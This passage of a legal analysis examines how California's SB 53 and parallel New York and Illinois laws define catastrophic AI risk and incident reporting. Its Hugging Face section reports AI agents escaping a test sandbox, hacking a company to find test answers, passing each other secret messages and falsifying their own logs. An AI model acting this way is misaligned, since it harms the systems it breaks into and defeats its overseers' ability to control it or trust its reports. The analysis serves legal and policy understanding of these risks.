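The developer could also argue that some of the $400 million is not property damage. The state laws count "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property such as data. Much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost sales while systems are down, and the laws do not specify whether lost sales are a loss of property. If $250 million of each company's cost was lost business, the remaining damage would total $450 million, well below the threshold even if the attacks counted as one incident. The RAISE Act of June 2025 also counted damage to rights in money, which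 would have given the government a better reply.

A cyber weapon made with a model's help could do $2 billion in damage in a single incident and still fall outside SB 53, because the law's weapons list omits cyber weapons and its cyberattack pathway excludes attacks that people direct. If the person had tricked the model into ignoring its safety rules, a prosecutor might try the remaining pathway, which covers models that evade control. That argument is weak because the person evaded the developer's control, while the model did what its user asked. The answer could change if the person launched the attack and then left the model to run it for weeks, since the cyberattack pathway applies when there is no "meaningful" human oversight, and no court has decided when oversight stops being meaningful.

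California's section on lost share value excludes the $5 billion fall in share prices, but the risk would not meet the definition even without that section, because giving a wrong answer is not one of the three pathways. For the same reason, the June House draft, which has no rule on share value, probably does not cover the error either.

The section would matter if the model had evaded control, for example by making trades that its user had forbidden. It mentions only "equity", not cryptocurrency or corporate bonds. Shares are equity, but bonds are debt. If the forbidden trades reduced the market value of bonds by $2 billion, the developer would have to argue instead that a lower market price is not damage to property at all.

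### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and had confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to a complaint California later filed, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

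Two of SB 53's three harm pathways fit these events. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. How much harm an escaped model does depends largely on its goal and whose systems it reaches. These agents' goal was to get test answers, and destroying things would have done little to advance it. The same skills used against a hospital network could have done much more harm.

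SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion does not settle whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because critical safety incidents have their own definition. But three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from one bodily injury to a full catastrophe. The only candidate left is deception, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through its conditions for the think tank LawAI:

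- The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
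- The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, a broader reading of the exception for evaluations than Arnold and Llerena's. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit that.

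State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About two weeks later, the research nonprofit METR published findings that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July.

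Falsified logs also help meet the condition on catastrophic risk, because a model that hacks well is harder to stop before the damage grows if it also falsifies its logs. OpenAI could still argue that hunting for test answers is very different from an attack that injures 51 people. The wording allows both positions, so a company reluctant to report could defend its silence, though a cautious one would report.

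Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem, which is that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or demonstrated greater risk, until it has investigated. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, but the law requires a report only once the company knows the incident qualifies. Even then, the report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

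The regular summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires might still have covered the break-in. A large developer's framework must also cover models that circumvent oversight inside the company. If OpenAI assessed what the escape implied for future risk, it had to summarize that assessment, regardless of the number of injuries. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward companies for assessing less.

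If a similar break-in happened in 2027, it would probably raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois, because both states copied California's four kinds of incident. Their 72-hour deadline would speed up reports but would not make more incidents reportable. The FRONTIER Act would avoid these doubts because it would count loss of control even when no one is injured. The Massachusetts Senate bill would remove only the argument over deception.

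In August, OpenAI itself asked California to expand SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. The requirement would apply before anyone is hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and raises the possibility that costly monitoring would hold back its smaller competitors. That may be so, but the proposal addresses the gap that OpenAI's own agents exposed.

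### The bar in company frameworks

The largest developers wrote safety frameworks before any state required them, and two of these frameworks set much higher thresholds for harm than SB 53 does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and limited the term to harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. SB 53's damage threshold is more than a hundred times lower, and the model need only contribute materially to the harm.

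The other three companies put no such number on the harm in their 2025 frameworks:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the term "severe harm" and listed the capabilities that could lead to it.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework listed catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from scams run at scale. This is broader than SB 53 in one respect, since the single-incident rule would probably exclude thousands of separate scams.
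- xAI's Risk Management Framework set some limits as test scores. One was that a model should lie on fewer than half the questions in an honesty benchmark. A score like that is easy to check, but it does not reveal how many people a failure might hurt.

All of these wordings predate January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and companies revise their frameworks often. A company's own definition can no longer replace the statutory one in California, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks as the law defines them. If a company planned only for disasters with thousands of victims, its framework would omit the chemical release that seriously injured 57 people and would not comply. Anthropic dealt with the difference by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and keeping its voluntary policy.

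The difference between the definitions' numbers may matter less than it seems, because companies mostly test what a model can do. For example, a test can show whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, regardless of how many people the novice might later attack. Capability thresholds of this kind don't require an estimate of the damage, and SB 53 lets each company define its own, in several tiers if it chooses. By late August 2026, OpenAI had announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

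The numbers could still affect safeguards. If a company concludes that its model might cause a $5 billion cyberattack, SB 53 requires it to describe how it assesses and manages that risk. But the law sets no required level of safety, so the company could reserve its strongest protections for disasters costing hundreds of billions, as long as it discloses this in its framework.

### What could pull the identical texts apart

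Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three state laws as what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Applying the wording consistently will be harder than coordinating it, because three sets of officials and courts will apply it from January 2027.

The shared text itself can mean different things in different states. The crime pathway covers conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it, and states define those crimes differently. In New York, assault generally means injuring someone. In California, it means attempting to injure someone, with the present ability to do it. In Illinois, it means making someone reasonably fear being struck, while striking them is battery, a separate crime that is not on the list.

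Suppose a model running a water plant, acting alone, poisons 60 people without killing them. That looks like assault in New York, but in Illinois a developer could argue that it was battery and so fell outside the pathway. A court would probably reject such an odd result and read "assault" in its everyday sense, but the Illinois legislature could have avoided the argument by adding the word "battery". "Theft by false pretense" has a similar problem, since it is California's term for what Illinois law calls theft by deception. None of the three laws defines "cyberattack".

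SB 53 also directs California courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The New York State Senate left that instruction out of its version. A California judge who is unsure whether three linked cyberattacks are one incident therefore has a reason to find that they are.

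A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the state's law, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The office could specify how likely a disaster must be before its risk is material, which injuries are serious, or when several attacks form one incident. It could not change the figure of 50 people, because a regulation cannot override the statute it implements. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power under SB 53. It may designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's.

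New York's office may also consider requiring more reports than the statute lists, including information from after a critical safety incident. It might use this power to ask about near misses like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would probably object that the legislature had already decided which incidents they must report.

The states also have different procedures for revising their laws. California's Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review by January 1, 2027. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, but its recommendations could still change which models that definition applies to. If California's legislature lowered the computing cutoff tenfold and the other two states did not, the same wording about 50 people would apply to many more models in California. The department must also try to align with any federal definition of a frontier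 model or developer, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes. A federal statute could therefore make California's coverage differ from the other states' even without preempting California's law.

In New York and Illinois, officials may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the severity threshold. New York's office must include any recommended updates in a yearly report starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency the same task from 2029. These reports are the most obvious official way to change the casualty number in the threshold, and California has no equivalent.

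Illinois's auditors will also interpret the definition, starting in 2028. Each auditor works for one developer at a time, so two auditors could accept opposite views of what counts as a single incident. But if the large developers all used the same few firms, those firms' usual interpretation might become the working definition long before a court ruled on it.

The attorneys general have the most power to make the definitions differ in practice, because in each state only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. One might sue a company that ignored a 1-in-1,000 risk of a catastrophe, while another might consider the same risk immaterial. A New York judge might find a California ruling persuasive but would not be bound by it.

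### Enforcement without the definition

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The closest SB 53 has come to being tested is two accusations against OpenAI, neither of which appears to have led to a penalty.

The first dispute came in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." A dispute like this depends mainly on what the company promised in its framework, so a court could decide it without ruling on what counts as a catastrophe.

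In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation comes closer to the definition, because evading control is one of the three pathways. OpenAI might argue that assessing loss of control is not always the same as assessing catastrophic risk, since a model can escape without being able to injure 51 people. But that defense would not excuse OpenAI for breaking a promise in its own framework, which SB 53 penalizes separately.

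Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Neither requires 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

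OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53 does not prevent a suit like this, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Bonta wants a judge to use the older laws to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its transparency rules.

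Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both defendants liable, the fines would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a far larger total for a company with as many users as OpenAI.

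Bonta could still try to base a claim on a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices. If that breach were a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the judge would have to decide what "catastrophic risk" means.
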